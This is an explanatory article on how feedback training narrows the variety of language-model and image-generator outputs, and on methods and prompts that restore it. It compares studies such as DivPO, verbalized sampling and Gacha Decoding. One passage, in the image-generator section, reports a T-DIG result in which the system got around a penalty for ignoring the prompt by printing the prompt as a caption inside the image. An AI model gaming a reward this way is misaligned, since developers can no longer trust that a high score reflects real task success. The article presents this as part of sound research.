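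Suppose, hypothetically, that diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.15 among all answers and from 0.22 to 0.16 among correct answers. The drop among correct answers (0.06) is 40% of the drop among all answers (0.15). By this measure, 40% of the lost variety is real narrowing and 60% comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83% |
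| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57% to 64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

The two programming benchmarks give quite different results, so no general rule applies even to programming. The low figures may also understate how much code narrowed, because embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. In a separate comparison of program structure, Think's correct solutions to HumanEval were fairly uniform.

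Harder problems also complicate the comparison, because diversity among correct answers can be measured only when a model gets a problem right at least twice in 16 attempts. A trained model does this on more of the difficult problems than its base model does, so the two averages may cover somewhat different problems.

Variety among correct answers is useful for majority voting, which improves accuracy by asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. On grade-school maths, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4. Think already got 93% of single attempts right, so it had little room to improve. It is fairer to compare two models that each got about 49% of algebra problems right on a single attempt. One had been trained only with automatic checks on maths, and the other was Think with its reasoning switched off.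 The first had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, while the second gained 7.

Voting can also make a shared mistake worse. On a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the models had converged on the misconceptions, so the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than a single attempt for every model.

Stories have no correct answer, so this method doesn't work for them. Post-trained Olmo 3 models lost about 63% of the base model's semantic diversity in storytelling. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 6.9 completely different stories, while 16 from either assistant were as varied as about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

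The base model is easy to beat because it hasn't been trained to follow requests. The judge also compared individual stories, so it could not penalise a model for repeating much the same story. Post-training is clearly an improvement for a reader who wants one story, but the win rate is little help in judging whether the gain in quality makes up for the repetition when someone wants 16 different stories.

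### Counting only the good answers

Shypula and colleagues tried to measure quality and variety together. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the variety among outputs that meet a quality standard.

Their first test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each prompt described the input to a function but left the function's purpose open. Models wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all the inputs. This method avoids embeddings and AI judges.

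Preference-tuned models were less varied than base and SFT models when quality was ignored, but more varied when only valid programs counted toward variety. Among the valid programs alone, however, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did.

A made-up case shows how these findings fit together. Suppose 4 of one model's 32 programs work, and all 4 are distinct. Another model writes 24 working programs, but only 10 of them are distinct. The second model repeats itself more, yet the user gets 10 distinct working programs instead of 4. Preference training can therefore make good answers more repetitive and still leave a user with more distinct ones, if enough of the model's answers were unusable before training.

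The size of this advantage depends on how one combines quality with variety. Besides counting distinct valid programs, Shypula and colleagues use a score based on pairs of programs, which treats a working program and a broken one as different. If a model's working programs were all identical and 10% of its programs worked, about 18% of pairs would count as different. If half worked, about 50% would, although the user would still have only one distinct working program. A higher pairwise score could therefore come partly from a change in how many programs work.

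In a test with 100 story-writing prompts and an AI judge, preference-tuned models scored higher than both SFT and base models. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and their dissimilarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two stories of quality 0.3 with a dissimilarity of 0.8 score 0.072, while two of quality 0.8 with a dissimilarity of 0.3 score 0.192. Because quality counts twice, a judge that favors polished assistant prose can easily tip the result toward preference-tuned models, so the programming result is more convincing.

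Taking quality into account also changes how small and large models compare. In both programming and creative writing, larger models from the same family generally had more effective diversity per answer. In *NoveltyBench*, however, the smallest version of Gemma 2 was the most useful over repeated requests.

### Which answers should vary?

Whether and how good answers should differ depends on the request. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight types.

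| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open design problem | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The approach |
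| Factual explanation | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Creative elements, such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

A single measure of variety treats all these differences alike. For instance, an embedding might register a difference when a maths solution is reworded but uses the same method.

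Jain and colleagues checked whether the categories match what people notice by asking volunteers to judge 105 pairs of GPT-4o's answers. Eleven volunteers judged whether the answers were meaningfully different in general, and another 11 used the definition for each type of task. The two groups largely agreed. AI judges that used the task definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of the group given no definitions, against 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier. The study was small and left out maths, but it suggests that people already apply different standards to different tasks.

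Asking for variety can introduce errors when a question has only one correct answer. When Jain and colleagues gave models general instructions to be diverse on such questions, the models gave about two different answers across five attempts, so at least one had to be wrong. Instructions tailored to the task avoided this in the three commercial models tested.

The choice of measures also affects whether variety seems to lower quality. For GPT-4o, the researchers found a large trade-off when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model. It became negligible when they counted differences relevant to the task and graded quality with a checklist written for each prompt. The trade-off was more noticeable in the two small open models, which were also worse at identifying the type of task.

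In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues found that variety that matters for the task doesn't necessarily collapse during preference training, even though earlier studies had reported that the model's probabilities become concentrated on fewer options for each token.

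## Does every system trained on feedback converge?

Not every system trained on feedback converges. Variety falls in many such systems, including image generators and models that learn from AI judges. But researchers have also trained language models on preferences and got more varied answers than before. Even where feedback narrows people's choices, separate groups can settle on different favourites.

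### Image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Developers often tune them with a reward model trained on people's choices between images. The training objective has the same form as in RLHF for chatbots, so the theory predicts the same narrowing.

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned two versions of the open image generator Stable Diffusion with two such reward models, PickScore and HPSv2. They measured variety with DreamSim, software designed to match human judgements of how similar two images look. The table shows how much of the untuned model's variety remained after tuning.

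| Model and reward | Ordinary tuning | With a KL penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 51% | 56% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 57% | 58% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 58% | 62% | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 60% | 62% | 69% |

Ordinary tuning removed 40% to 49% of the variety, and the KL penalty preserved little of it. Some of the lost variety probably came from bad images, since reward rose sharply. DRIFT, the researchers' own method, includes a bonus for images that differ from others made for the same prompt. It reached a higher reward than ordinary tuning in all four cases while keeping more variety, so at least part of the usual loss was unnecessary.

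The table favors DRIFT because it measures variety with DreamSim, which was also used to train DRIFT. On another measure, the effective number of different images, DRIFT kept 57% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's variety when tuning with PickScore, while ordinary tuning kept 47%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, trace part of the problem to the early steps of image generation. The first third of the steps set the overall structure and account for about 66% of the differences between images, but the usual KL penalty is weakest there. They strengthened the penalty in those steps and added a bonus for rare kinds of image. Software groups the images made for one prompt, and each image's bonus is √(N/n), where N is the total number of images and n is the number in its group. If nine of ten images show an elephant facing the viewer and one shows it side-on, the bonus is 1.05 for each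 of the nine and 3.16 for the tenth. Variety was 14% to 19% higher than with ordinary tuning, with similar or slightly better quality scores.

Tuned image generators converge on a recognisable style, which *Generative AI mode collapse* calls "the Midjourney look" after a popular generator. This may not be the style people like best. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on 70,000 ratings to predict individual users' tastes rather than the average taste. When the researchers used it to steer an image generator, people preferred the photorealistic results to the stylised "AI look". A generator tuned this way could give each user a narrow range of images, but a very different range for different users.

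Feedback can also reward variety directly. *T-DIG* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a prompt so that an image generator produces variations on a chosen aspect of the picture. When only variety earned a reward, measured variety nearly doubled, but the images no longer matched the prompt. The generator got around a penalty for ignoring the prompt by writing the prompt as a caption inside the image. Adding a penalty based on predicted human preferences solved this with almost no loss of variety. Training that includes a score learned from human preferences can therefore make output more varied.

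### Feedback from AI judges

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) found that replacing human raters with AI judges did not prevent convergence, which suggests that human taste is not the only cause. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, they compared ten open models, some trained on human preferences, some on AI preferences and some on neither.

Murthy and colleagues based one of their tests on an experiment in which people saw a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and picked the colour they most associated with it from 88 options, twice per word. If one person's two choices are closer to each other than to other people's choices, people have different associations and are not choosing at random. The researchers had each model play many individuals and looked for the same pattern. A second test was to judge which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

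No model came close to human diversity overall. Models trained on either kind of preference were generally less diverse than related models without that training. The Gemma models were a partial exception, because preference training did not reduce their diversity in the colour test when the researchers varied the temperature.

The comparison uses released models, which may differ in more than their preference training. But its result agrees with the fall in Olmo 3's variety during DPO, which also relied mostly on AI models for its preference pairs. In both cases, human taste may still have had an indirect influence through the AI models' own training.

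*Generative AI mode collapse* says that early Claude models, which learned partly from AI feedback, had a less unpleasant style than ChatGPT. This is an opinion about style, with no measurements of variety.

### Separate groups can choose different favourites

Feedback can concentrate people's choices without producing the same result everywhere. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest, split into eight groups, also saw how many times their own group had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

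Downloads were more concentrated in the groups that saw counts than among people who chose independently. But the groups had different hits. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came first in one group, 40th in another, and 26th among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

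Something similar happened in the two-number experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, where most training runs settled on 1 but some settled on 2. Language models are less independent than the eight groups of listeners, however, because their training data overlap and developers often train one model on another's answers. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that even models without RLHF pick up ChatGPT's habits this way. Models may therefore be similar more because of shared data than because of feedback.

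### When majorities choose the centre

The median voter theorem may seem to explain why feedback would favour average answers. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite option beats every other option in a majority vote, under these conditions:

- All the options lie on one line, for example from left to right.
- Each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.
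- Voters compare two options at a time, everyone votes honestly, and the majority wins.
- The median voter's favourite is one of the options.

According to a related result, competing parties will both move to the median. This result requires further conditions, including that there are only two parties and that they care only about winning.

Even when the theorem's conditions hold, the winner may not look moderate. If 51 of 100 people want a law rated 6 out of 7 and 49 want one rated 2, the median is 6, so the theorem predicts that the law rated 6 will win.

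Preference training usually doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Answers differ in length, tone, content and other ways, and with two or more dimensions, often no option beats all the others. The most moderate answer may be missing from the data. A reward model also doesn't rank answers by majority vote between pairs, as the example of the four stories showed. Training on pooled preferences may still produce centrist answers in particular cases, but the theorem gives no general reason to expect them.

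### Preferring the rare good answer

Standard DPO often trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only how to choose the pairs. Their method, DivPO, works in four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold picks out a group of good answers and a group of poor ones. At 30%, for instance, the good group contains every answer in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores.
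3. The rarest good answer becomes the preferred one, and the most common poor answer becomes the rejected one. Rarity can mean a low probability under the model or the use of uncommon words.
4. The model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

The researchers first asked models to invent people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job, in a format that a program could check. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, named more than 10% of them Astrid. The number of different values, averaged over the three attributes, was 24% of the number of valid answers for the starting model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO. Both methods used new answers from the model throughout training in this experiment.

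These percentages understate DivPO's gain over the starting model, which followed the required format only 46% of the time and so had fewer valid answers. A smaller sample contains fewer repeats, which raises the percentage of different names. In 10,000 attempts, the starting model produced about 1,400 different first names in valid answers, DPO about 1,200 and DivPO about 5,200. A version of DPO that trained on a fixed set of answers produced about 2,300, more than the starting model, although its percentage was lower (23% compared with 30%).

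The reward in that test was an automatic check. The next test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, and a reward model judged quality. With a 30% threshold, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's but scored 6.4% lower. They were 13.6% more varied than the starting model's and scored 39.6% higher, partly because DivPO more often gave exactly five words. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the lists included "witness". DivPO's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

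The advantage shrank in longer texts. When the starting model turned each list into a one-paragraph story, the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists, with a 2% lower quality score. They had 6% more distinct words than stories from the starting model's own lists, with almost the same quality. Word counts don't measure differences in plot, so they don't show how different the stories would seem to a reader.

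Developers can also ask people to rate creativity instead of general helpfulness, so that the ratings don't have to favour typical answers. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) collected more than 200,000 human responses from over 30 kinds of creativity test, along with people's ratings of how creative they were. They trained two small models to prefer the more creative response in each pair, giving more weight to pairs whose preferred response was novel, surprising, high in quality or different from the others. They report that these models produced more novel, varied and surprising answers than models trained with ordinary DPO, while quality remained high.

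### Splitting the KL penalty in two

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the objective instead of the data. They start from the fact that the KL penalty has two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. The first part therefore rewards variety and the second keeps the model close to its old habits. In ordinary RLHF and DPO, β controls both. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy term its own strength, α, and the best possible model becomes

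π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

With two answers and a reward model that matches the raters' split, this gives

odds after training = (odds before training)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

In the earlier example, 55% of raters prefer coffee to tea. The table shows how often the model suggests coffee if it starts out equally likely to suggest either drink, and if it starts out suggesting tea four times as often as coffee.

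| α | β | Coffee, from an equal start | Coffee, from a start favouring tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 53% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 23% |

The first and last rows show ordinary training, where α and β are equal. Raising both to 1 stops training from exaggerating the raters' slight preference, but it also brings back most of the model's earlier tendency to suggest tea. Raising α alone gives a balanced mix from either starting point.

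The formula also suggests why too much of this would harm quality. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference model's probabilities are raised to the power 0.1. If two answers have the same reward but the reference model gives one a million times less often, that answer ends up only about four times less likely. The reference model then does little to keep out strange answers, so the reward model has to give them low rewards.

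In tests with a small Mistral model, Slocum and colleagues found the best results between ordinary training and α = 1. They paired three measures of variety with three of quality, and in all nine pairs their method gave a better trade-off than raising the temperature of a DPO model. Quality still fell as variety increased, though the answers rarely became nonsense.

In mathematics, ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. With 128 attempts at each hard grade-school problem, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10%. It helps most when a user can make many attempts and recognise a good one. Matching the raters' split also isn't always desirable, because some disagreement is error, which ordinary training can filter out much as a majority vote would.

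### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy for the feedback loop in which common good answers receive more reinforcement than rare ones. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by how often the model currently gives it.

In the earlier example of two equally good answers with probabilities of 30% and 20%, the division changes the update signals to 0.4 and 0.6, so the rarer answer catches up instead of falling behind. The probabilities settle when they are proportional to the rewards, here at 50% each.

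Sinha and colleagues tested this on puzzles with a known set of valid solutions. The share of solutions that the trained model could find rose from 16% to 44% in one set, from 32% to 90% in another and from 10% to 61% in a third. When they used the method to design drug-like molecules, it found more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard approach.

All these rewards came from calculations, and applying the method to human preferences would raise two problems. First, counting how often an answer occurs is easy for puzzle solutions, but for stories it requires judging which ones are the same. Second, reward models have no natural zero. Rewards of 1 and 2 express the same Bradley-Terry preference as rewards of 101 and 102, but the first pair would give the answers shares of 33% and 67%, while the second would give them almost equal shares. Estimates for rare answers are also noisy,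 so the method needs a limit on how much it can multiply a reward.

### Protecting the choice of subject or viewpoint

Springer and colleagues use their method before preference training, to keep supervised fine-tuning from changing the descriptions that a model writes before each text. The method closed about 73% of the gap in story variety in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 56% in the 1-billion-parameter model, less than in the 2.5-billion-parameter model.

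The effect on ability was small. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 1.4 percentage points higher for the smallest model, 1.1 points lower for the middle one and about the same for the largest. The larger drawback is that developers must add descriptions to the pretraining data. Without this step, the 1-billion-parameter model recovered only 23% of the gap. The researchers did not add a preference stage, so it is unclear whether one would narrow the descriptions again.

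Dierking and colleagues developed stance-distribution matching, a method that lets developers set a target for how often a model expresses each viewpoint and adds a penalty for straying from it. Suppose ordinary RLHF would lead a model to take one side 99% of the time, and the developer wants an even split. In the simplest version of the theory, the model would take that side 91% of the time if the target and the RLHF result had equal weight, and 61% of the time if the target had 90% of the weight.

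The theoretical version of the method leaves the RLHF distribution within each viewpoint unchanged, so a model could alternate between two sides but give nearly the same argument each time it takes a given side. The practical version is even looser because it checks the mix of viewpoints across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet the target while always taking the same side on any given question. In a preliminary test with a small Llama model, with an AI judge rating the views, the method raised reward on one cultural scale while moving the mix of views on another closer to its target. The method also requires someone to decide what the target should be.

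### What remains of the claim

Not every system trained on feedback converges. DivPO used preference pairs and a reward model to train a model whose answers were more varied than the starting model's and scored higher on the reward model. Further training on preferences therefore need not reduce variety. The starting model had already been through post-training, however, so this result does not show that preference training can preserve all the variety of a base model.

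The evidence suggests that training will usually concentrate a model on fewer answers if it scores each answer separately, gives no credit for variety and rewards some acceptable answers more than others. This is especially likely when the KL penalty is weak. The answers it favors depend on the raters, the alternatives they see and the model's earlier tendencies, so they aren't necessarily safe or average.

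The exceptions may not yet make much difference to people who use chatbots. Researchers at Meta, Apple and Kuaishou, the Chinese company that makes the Kling video generator, helped develop some of these methods, but their papers describe experiments rather than released products. Commercial developers publish few details of their training, so some may already use similar methods.

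## Does asking for several answers at once bring variety back?

Asking for several answers in one reply, or for another answer in the same conversation, usually gives much more variety than sending the same request in separate conversations. Verbalized sampling, which also asks for each answer's probability, sometimes adds more. In the newest tests, it did better than a plain list on stories but worse on everyday questions.

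### Why a list differs from repeated requests

If someone sends "Tell me a joke about coffee" in five separate conversations, the model has no record of its other replies, so each reply is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the police-report joke has a 90% probability, all five replies will be that joke about 59% of the time.

A list request asks for five jokes in one reply. The model still writes one token at a time, but when it starts the second joke, the first is already part of the text it is continuing. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, express the difference in terms of probabilities. For a prompt x and answers y₁, y₂ and y₃, the probability of getting that set of answers is

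separate requests: p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x) · p(y₃|x)

one list: p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂)

A list of five jokes rarely repeats a joke, so once the model has told the police-report joke, most of the probability moves to other jokes. Suppose a direct request produces the police-report joke 90% of the time and another joke 6% of the time. If the model rules out the police-report joke and rescales the rest, the other joke's probability rises to 60%. A list can therefore be varied even if the model almost always gives the same answer to a direct request.

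This works only within a single reply. Lists from separate conversations are independent, so in this example two lists would both open with the police-report joke 81% of the time.

The table shows how the main methods would look for the coffee joke.

| Method | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Direct request | "Tell me a joke about coffee," in a new conversation each time |
| List request | "Tell me five jokes about coffee." |
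| In-context regeneration | "Tell me a joke about coffee," then "Tell me a different one" in the same conversation |
| Verbalized sampling | "Tell me five jokes about coffee, and give the probability of each." |

Troshin and colleagues tested the idea on grade-school maths problems, which have one right answer but can often be solved in several ways. They asked five versions of Qwen3 for solutions in separate requests, for a list of solutions, or for one new solution at a time with the earlier ones in the prompt. With separate requests, 31% to 48% of the calculation steps in a set of solutions were distinct, compared with 56% to 80% when the models gave one new solution at a time. The range for lists was 56% to 65%, but they usually contained only two to four solutions, and a smaller set has fewer chances to repeat a step.

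Accuracy usually fell by four percentage points or less. The two large drops were from 94% to 73%, when Qwen3-14B added solutions one at a time, and from 89% to 73%, when a small reasoning model wrote lists. Some of the lost accuracy may come from solutions that the scoring software could not read.

### Asking for a different answer

Zhang and colleagues' *NoveltyBench* also compared ways of getting eight answers per prompt from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, using the 100 prompts that eight of the researchers had answered themselves. Rewording the prompt each time gave only slightly more distinct answers than repeating it, probably because a model's most likely answer doesn't depend much on the exact wording. In-context regeneration, in which the model sees its earlier answers and is asked for a different one, worked much better. With it, all three models gave roughly as many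 distinct answers as the eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro got higher usefulness scores than the people did.

The comparison favours the models, because each person answered without seeing what the others had written. One person asked for eight different cars could probably name them too. The result shows that the models can produce as many different answers as a small group of people, but eight users who each ask once will still mostly get the same car. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the variety is not built into the models' distributions and users have to draw it out.

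Avoiding repeats can also be a mistake. A model that never repeats a number gets a perfect distinct count on the dice prompt, but it simulates a die poorly, because eight rolls of a real 20-sided die would all be different only about 20% of the time.

### How verbalized sampling works

The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025. Later in 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested regeneration, lists and their own method on somewhat newer models in *Verbalized Sampling*. Their method starts from the idea that different prompts collapse to different modes. A collapsed model gives the most likely reply to a prompt, but what that reply looks like depends on what the prompt asks for:

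- If the prompt asks for one joke, the most likely reply is one particular joke.
- If it asks for five jokes, the most likely reply is a list of different jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a list treats the jokes as equally likely.
- If it asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply is an attempt to describe the range of jokes in the model's original training text, including how common each one is.

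They designed the method as a response to typicality bias, but this reasoning would apply whatever had caused the collapse.

The stated probabilities may not match how often the model gives each answer. In the coffee example, the model listed five jokes with probabilities from 7% to 18%. It did not list the police-report joke, even though it had given that joke in reply to all five direct requests.

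### How much the probabilities add

The main experiment used 100 prompts for each of three tasks: continuing a poem, continuing a story and writing a joke about a given subject. It tested nine or ten models on each task, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt. Lists and verbalized sampling produced these in six separate replies of five answers each. The scores below measure semantic diversity from 0 to 100, averaged over the models and calculated without the stated probabilities. The last column shows the plain list's gain over a direct request as a share of verbalized sampling's gain.

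| Task | Direct | Regeneration | List | Verbalized | Share of the gain from the list alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 66% |
| Stories | 22.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59% |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 89% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking for several answers at once. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues still report a gain in creative writing of 1.6 to 2.1 times over a direct request. But the gain over a plain list is only 1.06 times for jokes and about 1.2 times for poems and stories.

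Regeneration did nearly as well as a list for jokes but not for poems or stories. The wording may have limited its results, because the follow-up message asked for "another response" rather than a different one.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On poems, GPT-4.1 scored 10.6 with either a direct request or a list, and 15.2 with verbalized sampling. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 10.2 with a direct request to 21.4 with a list, and also asking for probabilities added only one more point. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the plain list scored slightly higher than verbalized sampling.

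The scores also depend more on how much the lists differ from one another than on the variety within each list. Six lists of five answers make 435 pairs, of which only 60 are within the same list and 375 are between different lists. A model could write five very different jokes in every list and still score poorly if the lists were nearly the same.

Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

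| Task | Direct | List | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, both the ratings and the embeddings indicate that asking for a list produced nearly all of the added variety. For poems and stories, the ratings suggest that asking for probabilities mattered more than asking for a list. These ratings are the best evidence that asking for probabilities has an effect of its own, but the study is small. Each score is based on 30 pairs of answers from a single model, with a different model for each task, and raters agreed only moderately about poems.

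### What it costs, and how to adjust it

An AI judge scored the quality of the answers out of 100. On average across all the models, verbalized sampling lowered the score by about one point for poems and jokes and three points for stories. Plain lists lowered it by almost the same amounts.

Quality fell more in smaller models. On poems, verbalized sampling lowered quality by an average of 4.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.7 points for the larger GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a plain list lowered it by 2.2 points in the smaller models and 1.1 in the larger ones. On stories, verbalized sampling lowered GPT-4.1 mini's quality score from 50.1 to 43.4, and most of that drop also occurred with a plain list.

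Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gain more variety from the method, by a factor of 1.5 to 2. For the standard prompt on poems, the larger model gained more in only one of the two pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini 6.4.

Two variants gave more variety, although they made little difference for jokes. In one, the model reasons step by step before it writes the list. This raised the average for poems from 21.9 to 25.8 and for stories from 34.7 to 38.2. In the other, the model writes several lists in the same conversation, so it can avoid repeating answers from earlier lists as well as from the current one. This scored 23.2 for poems and 36.0 for stories, and the two larger models' poems scored five points higher for quality than with a direct request.

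Users can also set a probability threshold, for example by asking for five answers that each have a probability below 1%. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds generally produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. The threshold is only an instruction, and nothing checks whether the model would give those answers less than 1% of the time. It seems to work as a request for less obvious answers.

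### Is a plain list just as good?

Verbalized sampling can look better than it is when studies compare it only with a direct request. In an extreme example from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a travel destination produced only two different places, while a single request for destinations with probabilities produced about 35. But asking for a plain list of 35 destinations, without probabilities, would have the same advantage.

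*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers the model can think of. Its measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. For example, if a model gives 50 answers and 25 are distinct, with an average quality of 4 out of 10, the total is 100 out of a possible 500, so coverage is 20%. If a question has a fixed set of correct answers, coverage is the share of them that the model finds.

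They tested two models and put the instructions either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text that software places before a conversation. The table shows coverage after 50 answers. The simple questions have fixed sets of answers, such as the days of the week. The open questions are from *NoveltyBench*. Their scores are low partly because full coverage requires 200 good answers, so 50 can reach at most 25%.

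| Model and position of the instructions | Simple, plain list | Simple, verbalized | Open, plain list | Open, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user's message | 89.8% | 84.3% | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's message | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 72.0% | 79.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling is no better than a plain list and sometimes worse. Their results support this when the instructions are in the user's message, especially for GPT-4o. In the system prompt, however, asking for probabilities made no real difference to GPT-4o and helped Llama on the simple questions. The placement of the instructions had a larger effect than asking for probabilities, and both methods usually worked better in the user's message.

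### Tests on 2026 models

Both of those models are old. In the best recent comparison, *Gacha Decoding* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. They collected 256 answers per prompt from the commercial models and 512 from the open ones. They then discarded any answer whose quality score was below 95% of that model's average for direct requests on the same prompt.

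Each score in the next table is the effective number of different answers, based on embeddings. The everyday questions come from Infinity-Chat, and the story requests come from real users.

| Model | Everyday: direct | Everyday: list | Everyday: verbalized | Stories: direct | Stories: list | Stories: verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
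| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Inkling | 2.8 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

On everyday questions, 256 direct requests to Claude Opus 4.8 gave about as much variety as two completely different answers. Asking for plain lists raised that to nearly eight, and verbalized sampling raised it to about four. Lists also gave the most variety in all four models when the task was to write detailed prompts for an image generator.

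On stories, verbalized sampling scored highest for all four models after the quality filter. The stories from plain lists were varied but worse. Before the filter, Claude Opus 4.8's lists scored 9.7, compared with 8.3 for verbalized sampling. But only 19% of the stories from lists passed the filter, compared with 47% from verbalized sampling and 80% from direct requests. For Inkling, fewer than 4% of the stories from lists passed.

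### Why the studies disagree

Geng and colleagues suggest two reasons why plain lists did better in their tests than in the original study of verbalized sampling. They tuned the number of answers per list, and they collected far more answers for each prompt. List length probably matters, since a longer list gives the model more previous answers to avoid. But it can't explain the whole difference. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of poems per list from 3 to 20, verbalized sampling gave better quality than plain lists at the same level of variety, with both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

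Average embedding distance and the number of distinct answers also measure different things. For example, one set of ten answers might contain five pairs of duplicates, each pair on a very different subject, while another contains ten different answers on one subject. If the embedding distance is 0.6 between answers on different subjects and 0.4 between different answers on the same subject, the first set has an average distance of 0.53 and the second 0.40, even though the first has only five distinct answers and the second has ten. Verbalized sampling could therefore score higher on average distance while a plain list gives more distinct answers.

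The results conflict less once we separate short answers from long ones. On short answers, verbalized sampling ranges from slightly better than a plain list to clearly worse. Even the original study found that adding probabilities to a list of jokes helped little. For stories, both that study and the 2026 tests found an advantage for verbalized sampling.

### Long lists and repeated lists

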